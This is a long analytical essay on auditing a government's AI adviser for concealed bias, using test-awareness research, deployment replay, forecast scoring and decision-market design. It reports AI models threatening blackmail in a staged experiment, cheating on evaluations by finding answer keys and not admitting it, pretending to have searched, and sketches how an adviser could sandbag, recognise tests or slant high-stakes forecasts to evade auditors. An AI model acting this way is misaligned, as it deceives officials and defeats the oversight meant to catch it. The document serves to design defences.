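The control is essential because it is easy to read too much into staged misbehaviour. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) criticised many such tests for lacking control conditions. It also describes an Anthropic experiment in which models threatened to blackmail a fictional user after the experimenters had closed off the harmless options one by one, until blackmail looked like the model's best choice. Such an experiment can show what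 a model is capable of, but an official needs to know how her adviser tends to behave.

Questioning a model may not be enough to find a hidden goal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model. Auditors with access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not. The Foundation recommends an American evaluator that answers to Congress, because government agencies have good reason to look for advice that favours a developer but much less reason to look for advice that favours the government of the day. A ministry could let its national audit office write and keep some of the test questions.

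### How the answers leak

Test questions are useful only while the adviser cannot find the answers. Hamin and Edelman, writing in November 2025 for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), described a search of the centre's old test logs for cheating. Some models had looked up published solutions to hacking puzzles. Others, while fixing a software fault, had found a later version of the software that already contained the fix. Successful lookups appeared in at least 0.3% of the puzzle logs and 0.1% of the software test logs.

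Those rates are low, but CAISI found that only OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, two of the more capable models it had tested, solved puzzles this way. Both are now old. The centre also discovered it had left one answer in a configuration file that the models could open, so a test can leak answers even without internet access.

More recent models still look for shortcuts. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat on some cybersecurity tasks, often by searching the internet for solutions. The models did not reliably admit to it afterwards. The Decoder reports that in one case Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, identified the published test, and found the answer key. Anthropic later flagged 11 unintended solutions in one version of that test and lowered the model's score from 86.81% to 86.57%. The leak barely affected the score,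 but it showed that a model that recognises a test can go on to obtain its answers.

If the adviser normally has internet access, a ministry does better to leave it on during tests, because losing it is a clue that something is different, and to ask questions whose answers are not online. The auditors should keep the answers off any network the adviser can reach, and read its search logs for attempts to find them. They should also use each question only once, because the adviser's maker may store it and train a later version on it.

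### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, measured it in four models working as research assistants. They built a simulation that imitated the tools and message formats of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and had another model play the user and supply the results of the assistant's actions. They then recreated tasks from UK AISI's own use of Claude Code and asked models to tell the real transcripts from the simulated ones.

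On these ordinary tasks, even the best model picked out the simulation only 62% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. But Souly and colleagues had built the simulation to test whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and the models recognised those scenarios much more reliably. They often explained that the situation was unusually sensitive and high-stakes.

Souly and colleagues distinguish test awareness caused by the environment, such as a database that returns implausible results, from awareness caused by the task. They could fix most of the first kind by building a better simulation, but the second kind comes from what the auditors want to ask about.

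They found no sabotage, but noted that a model might attempt it only when highly confident of not being caught. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 17% of cases when it reasoned before answering, compared with 36% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lower rate may not mean that the newer model recognises fewer tests, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) treats such remarks as a lower bound on awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models and found that, for each one, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to tell test prompts from real ones with moderate accuracy.

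Telling the model that a request is real doesn't solve the problem. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models given this assurance still put the probability of a test at between 15% and 55%.

Awareness of being tested also makes bad results harder to interpret. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026) followed a security incident during the institute's own testing. In one test, Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, often took actions that it called harmful when researchers asked about them separately. If a model correctly says it is in a simulation and then misbehaves, it is harder to tell whether it would do the same in real use. A ministry that caught its adviser in a honeypot would face the same doubt, and the adviser's maker would probably raise it.

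### Replaying real requests

One way to make a test look real is to use real requests. OpenAI tried this in a method it calls deployment simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe in five steps:

1. Draw recent conversations with the current model at random. Keep each one up to a message from the user, and delete the rest.
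2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the grading instructions, and count each kind of misbehaviour to predict how common it will be after release.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the rates with the predictions.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. They compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's older tests, which reuse prompts that had caused trouble before. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the older tests in 7 (54%). Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremist content. No model had failed the tests for that content, so they could not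 show whether the rate was rising or falling.

Predicting the size of each rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better on average than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one, though it usually did better where rates had changed substantially. Its worst miss was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues blame most of the error on differences between the replay system and the real one. This miss should worry an official, because an adviser that pretends to have consulted a source is misleading her about its evidence.

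The replays were much harder to recognise than traditional tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of those from real conversations. Its reasoning showed signs of test awareness roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in real conversations. In the replays, all three measures of awareness stayed within 2.6 times their real-world rates.

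A ministry could use the method before switching to a new version of its adviser, for example by replaying 5,000 of last year's requests and having reviewers look closely at any reply that differs from the old one. It can also turn a real request into a matched pair by changing only the supplier's name, which keeps the background detail authentic. The ministry must keep its own records to do this. When Williams and colleagues used old public chats instead of recent private ones, their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with the private ones.

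### What 300 clean tests can establish

Suppose the adviser takes 300 independent tests and slants none of its answers. If it slants a proportion p of answers, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives the upper bound on p with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

The bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tests, and 0.01% takes about 30,000.

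A bound of 1% still leaves room for a lot of harm, because it would allow up to 100 slanted answers in a year with 10,000 requests. An adviser that slanted five answers in every 1,000 would pass all 300 tests more than one time in five, even if it recognised none of them.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that reviewers catch every slanted answer. Ten rewordings of each of 30 questions are closer to 30 independent tests than to 300. If reviewers notice only 60% of slanted answers, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.7%.

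Most importantly, tests and real requests must look alike to the adviser. If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, only about 30 of the 300 are evidence of its ordinary conduct, and the bound rises to nearly 10%. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no bound, although the auditors would see the same 300 clean answers in every case.

### Why the most important requests are the hardest to imitate

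A ministry may ask thousands of questions a year about grants and staffing, but only one about whether to close a border. A random sample of 300 requests would probably not include it. Even much larger samples can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of one million.

Auditors can invent border crises to test the adviser, but it may recognise them as tests because the stakes are high. A real crisis also leaves traces in the news, in embassy reports and in officials' diaries, which show cancelled meetings. An adviser connected to the ministry's systems could look for those traces, and auditors would struggle to fake them all.

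Souly and colleagues note that recognising the task does less damage if it happens equally often in real use. An adviser that suspects a test whenever someone mentions closing a border would be suspicious in a real crisis too, so its behaviour in the test would still be informative. That may be true in the first hour of a crisis, but after two days of news coverage the adviser would have much better evidence that the request was real.

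Researchers are trying to make staged situations more convincing. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), the simulator drafts several next moves, uses suggestions from a copy of the model under test to make them more realistic, and continues with the most convincing one. This made the tests harder to tell from real use, especially with a more lifelike coding environment. However, the method relies on the model to report honestly what looks fake, and an adviser that is hiding something might give poor suggestions.

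Replaying an old crisis gives a test authentic detail, but the adviser may know how the crisis ended. A ministry could instead run the test while a crisis is still under way. When an official asks which of two firms should supply emergency generators, and the adviser's maker has a stake in one of them, the system would send the same request to a second, isolated copy of the adviser with the firms' ownership swapped. Both requests would arrive amid the same news and urgency. Officials would act only on the reply to the true request, but a large difference between the replies would be a reason to look again before signing. This works only if the adviser can't look up who owns the firms, and one pair of replies wouldn't be enough to show a pattern.

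Because important requests are few, auditors can run many tests for each real one. Suppose the adviser can't tell which requests are tests and gives slanted answers to five important ones. If 3% of all requests are hidden tests, there is about a 14% chance that at least one of the five is a test. If half of all apparent high-stakes requests are tests, the chance is 97%. The auditors would still have to make each of these tests convincing and recognise the slant in the answers.

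### Replaying requests to a superhuman adviser

Replay has an advantage against a superhuman adviser because no auditor has to invent a request good enough to fool it. But the rest of the setting must also match. An adviser that searches databases needs believable results during the replay, and the system usually has to simulate some of them. Williams and colleagues tested simulated results on coding work by showing GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation of the same session. When the simulator had access to past records and a copy of the original code, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. That result applies only to GPT-5.4 as the judge, and a stronger adviser might notice a date, a missing file or a delay that GPT-5.4 overlooked.

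Auditors can ask the adviser to tell replays from live requests. If it succeeds, they know the test is flawed, but they learn much less if it fails, because it might be guessing badly on purpose. A second model from another company could repeat the exercise, though a weaker model may miss clues that the adviser would notice. Tools that look for awareness in the adviser's internal activity would help, provided the adviser did not help build them, unlike the fake interpretability tool in *AI 2027*.

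Auditors may also struggle to mark the answers. Counting masks in a warehouse remains a fair test however capable the adviser is, because anyone can compare its estimate with the total. Matched pairs also work fairly well, since reviewers can notice that two answers differ without knowing which is better. But a superhuman adviser might slant its wording too subtly for reviewers to see and still change what officials decide. Auditors could test for that effect by giving each answer to a different group of officials and comparing their decisions. To have a good chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 60% in favour of the adviser's maker, they would need nearly 400 officials in each group, which few ministries could arrange more than occasionally.

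Old requests also reflect what officials asked of a weaker adviser. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show that replay would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do. If the new adviser can negotiate with suppliers, and the old one only drafted letters to them, last year's requests contain no negotiations to replay. The ministry could start by letting the new adviser negotiate only small contracts, with people checking each one, and use those records to build the next round of tests, though it would still have no record of how the adviser behaves when a contract is worth billions.

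## Intelligence forecasts, the Metaculus Cup and the scoring of every prediction

Auditors don't have to disguise their tests if they grade the adviser's real work. When an adviser forecasts whether a ceasefire will hold until March, it is advising the minister and also being tested on a question whose answer nobody can look up yet. Because every forecast is a test, the adviser can't limit its honesty to the occasions when it is tested.

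To grade a forecast, the auditors need it as a number. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in a report that the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote it thought readers would understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement. Nobody could have graded the phrase afterwards either, because it was compatible with both victory and defeat.

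### How the Brier score works

The usual grade for a forecast of a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An adviser that gives a ceasefire an 80% chance of holding scores 0.04 if it holds and 0.64 if it collapses. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 on each forecast.

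The squaring is there for a reason. If auditors graded on plain distance from the outcome, an adviser that believed the chance was 70% would do best to say 100%, because its expected penalty would fall from 0.42 to 0.30. The Brier score removes that temptation. If the true probability is p and the adviser reports q, then

expected score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The adviser's report doesn't affect the first term, p(1 − p). The second term, (q − p)², is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals p. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting its true belief.

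Scoring is only a weak guarantee of honesty. Honest forecasts get the best expected score, but an adviser that wants something more than a good score can slant its forecasts with little penalty. Reporting 80% when it believes 50% worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.09.

Auditors also check calibration, which is how closely the adviser's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 80% of the events it calls 80% likely should happen. Calibration alone isn't enough. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. A good forecaster also gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

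### Six years of Canadian intelligence forecasts

Intelligence agencies seldom score their forecasts, but a study of a Canadian unit shows that they could. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, graded 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa made by 15 government analysts between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts rated the likelihood of each forecast from 0 to 10 in the internal versions of their reports, but the numbers did not appear in the finished reports. In one forecast, an analyst judged it very unlikely (1 in 10) that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war in the next six months. Two experts from outside the unit determined what had happened, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both of them graded.

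The analysts did very well, with an average Brier score of 0.074, compared with the 0.240 they would have got by giving every event the same average probability. In 94% of cases they were on the right side of 50%. Their probabilities were typically about 13 percentage points away from the true frequencies, mostly because the analysts were too cautious. When Mandel and Barnes moved the forecasts further from 50% on the unit's own scale, for example from 75% to 90%, the gap shrank to under 5 points, though they fitted that correction to the same forecasts they tested it on.

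In a 2017 follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes graded 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely" and found that the analysts did as well on the key judgments as on the rest. This is some evidence against the concern that the earlier questions may have been easy.

The more serious limit is that the 2014 study scored only 1,514 of the analysts' 3,881 judgments, or 39%. A quarter of the judgments explained events rather than predicting them, and another 15% were conditional forecasts, about what would happen if something else did. Some forecasts were worded too vaguely to turn into a number. Of those with numbers, about one in five had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst had not defined the event precisely enough. An adviser could deliberately make its forecasts this vague to avoid a bad score.

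### AI forecasters in late 2026

Officials can now use an AI forecaster with a strong record. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting website Metaculus, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, the Hindustan Times reported. Entrants had to predict, for example, the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who had not been aboard a particular ship. One man in Texas built the winning program in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. In July, forecasters on the site had given a bot a 15% chance of winning the cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

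Also in July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events. Several systems' scores on ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing test, were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' scores. The institute concedes that its superforecasters last took part in 2024, so it has to extrapolate from their old answers.

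Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, disputes the result. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the 2024 group worked mostly alone, although teams do better, and rarely updated their forecasts. It also cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices the model had access to. A ministry should probably care more about the model copying market prices than about who won. The ministry's own questions, such as whether a prison contractor will hire enough guards by June, have no market price to copy, so a record earned on public questions may not carry over to them.

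Metaculus ran its own comparison between January and April, with a team of leading bots against ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bots trailed by an average of 1.25 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had trailed by 20 points. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. But by November, Astral Codex Ten described specialised forecasting systems as equal to or better than the best people on ordinary questions, with general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. Mantic, which builds such systems, has already worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

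### Where good forecasters keep missing

Forecasters with a record like this can still be badly wrong about one subject, as they have been about AI for several years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the two groups had been about equally accurate overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all.

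Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the following 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Astral Codex Ten notes that this summer the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, before the end of the year. Mint's *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems* reported that OpenAI then published a solution to one.

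One miss at 5% proves little, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. The forecasts also haven't all been bad. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* singles out one cybersecurity test as the exception for that year, with the median forecast 20 percentage points too low. Because different kinds of AI progress are correlated, several years of misses may be one mistake repeated, as some experts believe.

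Another explanation is that a habit that helps forecasters on other subjects hurts them on AI. Metaculus instructs its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for elections and border disputes, but it produces forecasts that are too low year after year on AI, which has been changing fast. A good overall score hides the problem because AI questions are a small share of the total.

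A minister who has relied on an AI adviser to forecast oil prices and elections might now ask it how soon AI will be able to do her tax inspectors' work. If the adviser wrongly predicts slow progress, the error might be honest, or it might serve the company that made the adviser, which may want regulators to think they have plenty of time. Scoring forecasts about AI separately from other forecasts would reveal the error but not the motive. If rival companies' systems missed by the same amount, however, an honest shared mistake would be the more likely explanation.

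### Ten slanted forecasts among a thousand

Deliberate slanting on a few important questions is even easier to lose in an average. Suppose an adviser makes 1,000 forecasts in a year and reports 990 of them honestly. The other ten concern high-stakes decisions. The adviser believes that each of these events has a 50% chance, correctly, but says 80% because the higher figure pushes ministers towards the option it favours. Each slanted forecast adds (0.8 − 0.5)², or 0.09, to its expected score. Over the whole year the average rises by

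10 × 0.09 / 1,000 = 0.0009

If the 990 honest forecasts were all at 90%, chance alone would give the year's average a standard deviation of about 0.0076, more than eight times the effect of the slant. An adviser that kept slanting one forecast in a hundred would have to make roughly 280,000 forecasts in total before the effect reached two standard deviations.

Now suppose the auditors had marked those ten questions as high-stakes before anyone knew the outcomes. If the adviser's 80% is honest, about eight of the ten events should happen. The auditors decide to raise an alarm if five or fewer do. An honest adviser would set off the alarm about 3% of the time, and the slanting one about 62% of the time. Other rules give different trade-offs:

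| Forecasts marked in advance | Alarm if this many events or fewer happen | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching the slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 5.8% | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 3.3% | 62% |
| 10 | 6 | 12.1% | 83% |
| 20 | 12 | 3.2% | 87% |

The same method works when the forecasts aren't all at 80%. The auditors add up the stated probabilities to get the expected number of events, then check whether the actual number is too far from it to be luck. If the adviser might overstate some risks and understate others, these errors could cancel out in the total, so the auditors should also note beforehand which direction of error on each forecast would benefit the adviser or its maker.

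The test often misses mild slants. If the adviser reported 60% when its real estimate was 50%, a rule with a false alarm rate of about 5% would catch it only 17% of the time. The test also assumes that the ten events are independent. If all ten depended on whether one ceasefire held, an honest adviser would fail 20% of the time. And the result comes late, because ministers will have acted on most of the ten forecasts before the last outcome is known.

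An alarm isn't proof of dishonesty either, since the adviser may just be worse at hard questions. In the Canadian study, the analysts were more overcautious on the forecasts that mattered more to policymakers, though they weren't being dishonest. But their caution pulled the numbers towards 50%. It would be more suspicious if an adviser's important forecasts all leaned towards the same policy.

### Keeping a record that nobody can tidy up

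The test only works if the ministry records each forecast before the outcome is known. Inferring probabilities from the wording of old reports is unreliable. *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on an American study that did this, notes that the probabilities people read into intelligence reports closely matched their own opinions. Testing the adviser on past events is no substitute for live forecasts either. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, casts doubt on several claims that AI had beaten superforecasters, because they rested on old questions whose answers could have leaked to the models. It also warns that models can't reliably pretend not to know something. The software should therefore save every probability when the adviser gives it, with the date and the exact wording of the question, and send a copy to the national audit office the same day.

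Officials have to save every prediction in a form that auditors can grade. If the adviser says that a supplier "could" raise its prices, the official should send the question back and ask for a probability, an amount and a date. Officials can also get gradable predictions from some advice that looks ungradable. When the finance minister asked about switching systems, for example, officials could also have asked for the chance that the current supplier would raise its price by more than 10% at the next renewal.

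Choosing the high-stakes classes in advance prevents auditors from finding a slant that isn't there. If they sorted 1,000 honest forecasts at 80% into 100 groups of ten, about three groups would fail the test by luck, and an auditor could later pick one of them and invent a reason why it was special. Choosing in advance also stops officials who like the adviser from deciding, after a bad miss, that the question was never very important. The audit office could publish the classes internally each January: military action, border closures, contracts over £100 million, and anything that affects the adviser's maker.

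The adviser may work out which questions belong to these classes and be more careful with them. That would mostly be good, since honesty matters most in those forecasts. But it could also move the slant to questions just outside these classes, such as one about a contract worth £95 million, so the auditors should change some of the boundaries each year without announcing it.

People with no stake in the answer should judge whether each forecast came true. An official who acted on a forecast of 80% has a motive to count an ambiguous outcome as a yes. Even disinterested graders disagree about ambiguous outcomes, as the two Canadian experts did on one forecast in ten, and with only ten high-stakes forecasts, a single disputed outcome can decide whether the adviser fails. Two outsiders could grade each high-stakes forecast separately, with a third to settle disagreements. None of this takes very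 long. If the average forecast takes 15 minutes to resolve, 1,000 forecasts take 250 hours a year.

### Grading the adviser without overruling it

An official who keeps such a record will sometimes be sure that the adviser is wrong and want to change its number. Evidence from the University of Michigan and two other American universities suggests that she usually shouldn't. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested predictions of which of 30 technology projects then raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most. Language models compared every pair of projects twice, using anonymous summaries of about 500 words. Between them, 346 managers made the same comparisons, and three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects. The researchers deposited the predictions in a public archive before the results were known.

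Csaszar and colleagues measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. The best investor scored 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19. Merging the best model's ranking with the best investor's gave a score of 0.67, worse than the model alone. In Smelser (2026), *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, Felipe Csaszar says, "If you include a human in the mix, performance decreases." He and his colleagues call this an augmentation trap, because when a machine's judgment is much better than a person's, adding the person's judgment mostly adds the person's errors.

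With only thirty projects, the fall from 0.74 to 0.67 could be luck. The study also merged finished rankings by formula, so it can't show what happens when a person and a model discuss a case. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented predictions*, found that AI assistants made human forecasters more accurate. The two results are compatible, because listening to a strong forecaster helps a weak one even though averaging their forecasts is often less accurate than using the strong one's alone.

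Csaszar and colleagues warn against overriding, in which a person's judgment replaces or dilutes the adviser's. An audit leaves the forecast unchanged and gathers evidence about it. Suppose the adviser puts the chance of a dock strike at 80% and the official thinks it is 50%. She records her figure beside the adviser's, and on a high-stakes question her objection prompts a second look. Otherwise the ministry plans on 80%. Her 50% will score 0.25 whatever happens, where lower is better. The adviser's 80% will score 0.16 on average if it is right about the risk, and 0.34 if the true chance was 50%. After enough disagreements, the average scores show whose numbers deserve more weight. If she had replaced the adviser's figure with her own, the ministry would have lost the evidence needed to compare them.

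The Kickstarter results also show that a forecaster with a better overall score can do worse on the largest projects. The managers' full ranking was hardly better than chance, but their top five raised 85% as much as the five most successful projects. The best investor ranked the whole list much more accurately, but the investor's top five raised only 50% as much. Most of the money went to a few projects, and the managers happened to be right about those. A ministry that chose between two advisers on their average scores could easily pick the one that is worse on its largest decisions.

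### When no person can match the adviser

Officials can keep scoring an adviser's forecasts against outcomes however capable it becomes. They do not need to know why it gave a dock strike an 80% chance to see whether the dockers walked out, and counting how many of ten events happened takes no expertise. As the adviser improves, scoring remains more dependable than planted errors or staged temptations, which depend on auditors who can write a convincing brief or recognise a slanted one.

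Auditors usually judge a forecaster against others who answered the same questions, because a Brier score of 0.15 might be excellent on one set of questions and poor on another. Once the adviser beats every human, however, auditors learn little from seeing it do so again. A mechanical rule can still serve as a minimum standard, and can be harder to beat than it sounds. In a study of biathlon, *Predictive judgment, continuity baselines, and earned deference in elite sport selection*, experts were right in 52.2% of 209 forecasts, while a rule that assumed continuity was right in 58.4%. But a superhuman adviser could easily beat such a rule while withholding some of its ability.

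Calibration tests compare the adviser's stated probabilities with what happened, so they don't need an outside comparison. They would still catch an adviser that says 80% when it believes the chance is 50%, but not one that withholds what it knows. Suppose the adviser can tell which five of ten high-stakes events will happen but reports 50% for all ten. Its calibration is perfect, because half of the events happen. Its Brier score is 0.25 when it could have been close to zero, but auditors can't tell from the score whether the adviser withheld what it knew or the events were unpredictable.

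Nobody yet knows how predictable such events are. AI forecasters may level off slightly above the best humans because the remaining uncertainty is chance, or they may go far beyond them. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives the second outcome a probability of about 70%. If a rival company's system scored 0.10 on the same ten questions, the auditors would know that the adviser could probably have done better. The ministry should therefore buy a second set of forecasts on its high-stakes questions. This has become affordable. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the AI company FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars.

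Long-range forecasts are the hardest to audit, because the outcome arrives too late to help. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test them properly over several years. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives three estimates of the chance that the rate of common colds would halve by 2040: 7% from FutureSearch's system, 8.8% from the system of another company, Preseen, and 5–10% from a human superforecaster. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three may rely on the same published research and the same assumption that things will go on much as before.

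A health minister deciding whether to fund the work can also ask for shorter-term forecasts, such as whether a nasal spray will pass a large trial by 2029. In the meantime, auditors can check whether the adviser's long-range answers contradict one another. If the adviser predicts the trial result correctly, the minister will have some reason to trust it about trials. That would not show that its 2040 figure is sound, because an adviser could forecast the trial accurately to gain trust for a slanted 2040 figure.

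## Decision markets and the scoring of advice that changes outcomes

Recommendations are harder to grade than weather forecasts, which anyone can check a day later and which don't affect the weather. Suppose a health ministry wants to bring ambulance waiting times below a target by next winter, and can afford either to hire more crews or to buy new dispatch software. If it hires the crews, it will never find out how well the software would have worked. The advice can also change the result, since fewer paramedics may apply if the adviser publicly predicts that the hiring drive will fail.

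### How an adviser can gain by talking down an option

Officials can still ask for a forecast about each option and score the forecast for the option they choose. In 2010, the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm showed that this can reward lying. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) restates their example with the Brier score, and the same numbers also apply to the ambulance example.

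Suppose hiring crews has a 50% chance of meeting the target, the software has a 25% chance, and the adviser knows this. The ministry will take whichever option the adviser rates higher. If the adviser is honest, the ministry hires crews, and the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.25, where lower is better. If the adviser says that hiring has only a 20% chance, the ministry buys the software. It can then grade only the 25% forecast for the software, which was honest, and the expected score improves to

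0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875

The false 20% costs the adviser nothing, because the ministry never hires the crews. But the chance of meeting the target has halved.

The lie improves the adviser's score because even an honest forecast has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is lower, and so better, when the event is easier to predict. An adviser whose advice officials act on can reduce p(1 − p) by steering them towards an option with a more predictable result, whereas one that only forecasts the weather can't affect it. A calibration test would not reveal this, since about a quarter of the software schemes would succeed, as the adviser said. If officials always follow its advice, the adviser decides which of its forecasts they will score.

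Decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, have the same flaw. A decision market runs a prediction market for each option, which pays traders for improving on the current forecast. The decision maker picks the option with the best final forecast, and the organisers cancel the bets on the rest. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance, but the last trader knows that solar's real chance is one third. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company picks wind and her solar bet is cancelled, so she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, the worse investment, and pays her for correcting the solar forecast.

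### Giving every option some chance

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can reward honesty about every option only if the decision maker might choose any of them. They propose choosing partly at random, then dividing the ordinary score by the chosen option's probability of being selected.

Suppose the health ministry takes the adviser's favourite with 95% probability and the other option with 5%. If the adviser talks down hiring, the ministry will still hire crews one time in twenty, and the 20% forecast then has an expected Brier score of 0.34. The adviser's expected scores are:

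| How the ministry chooses and scores | Honest adviser | Adviser that talks down hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the favourite, ordinary score | 0.250 | 0.188 |
| 95% and 5%, ordinary score | 0.247 | 0.195 |
| 95% and 5%, score divided by the chance | 0.438 | 0.528 |

Random choice alone isn't enough, because the ministry tests the lie too rarely for it to hurt the adviser's average score. Dividing the score by 5% multiplies it by 20, which makes up for the rarity. Each option then counts in full, and lying worsens the expected score by 0.09. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who can mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question she never marks, so she has to be willing to mark any of them and give more weight to the ones she marks less often.

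Over 100 decisions about ambulance schemes, a ministry that always followed an honest adviser would meet about 50 targets. The random choices would lower that to about 49. If the adviser lied every time and the ministry always believed it, the ministry would meet 25.

Choosing at random could do enormous harm in a crisis. Suppose an adviser puts the chance of war at 2% if the navy waits and 60% if it opens fire. No minister would open fire because of a random draw. Chen and colleagues concede that a commitment to choose at random may not be credible. An adviser that predicts the minister will back out has no incentive to report accurately on the option she would never take. She could make the chance of opening fire tiny, but Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that training a model this way takes more data as the probabilities shrink.

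Small, reversible policies are better suited to random choice, and governments already run randomised trials of policies such as the wording of tax reminders. A ministry with 200 job centres could pick 10 at random to use the appointment system its adviser advised against, and give the other 190 the one the adviser prefers. Within months it could compare the adviser's forecast for each system with the results, and switch the 10 centres over if the adviser was right. This works however capable the adviser is, because auditors only have to count results. But as the adviser improves, the option it rejects will more often be the worse one, and officials will find the trials harder to justify.

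### Rewarding results instead of accuracy

A ministry could also reward the adviser according to how well its recommendations turn out. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome to a decision maker who always follows the recommendation. If the expert's pay depends on predicting the details of the outcome correctly, the expert will sometimes earn most by recommending a bad option that is easy to predict. Only payment schemes that amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the result avoid this problem.

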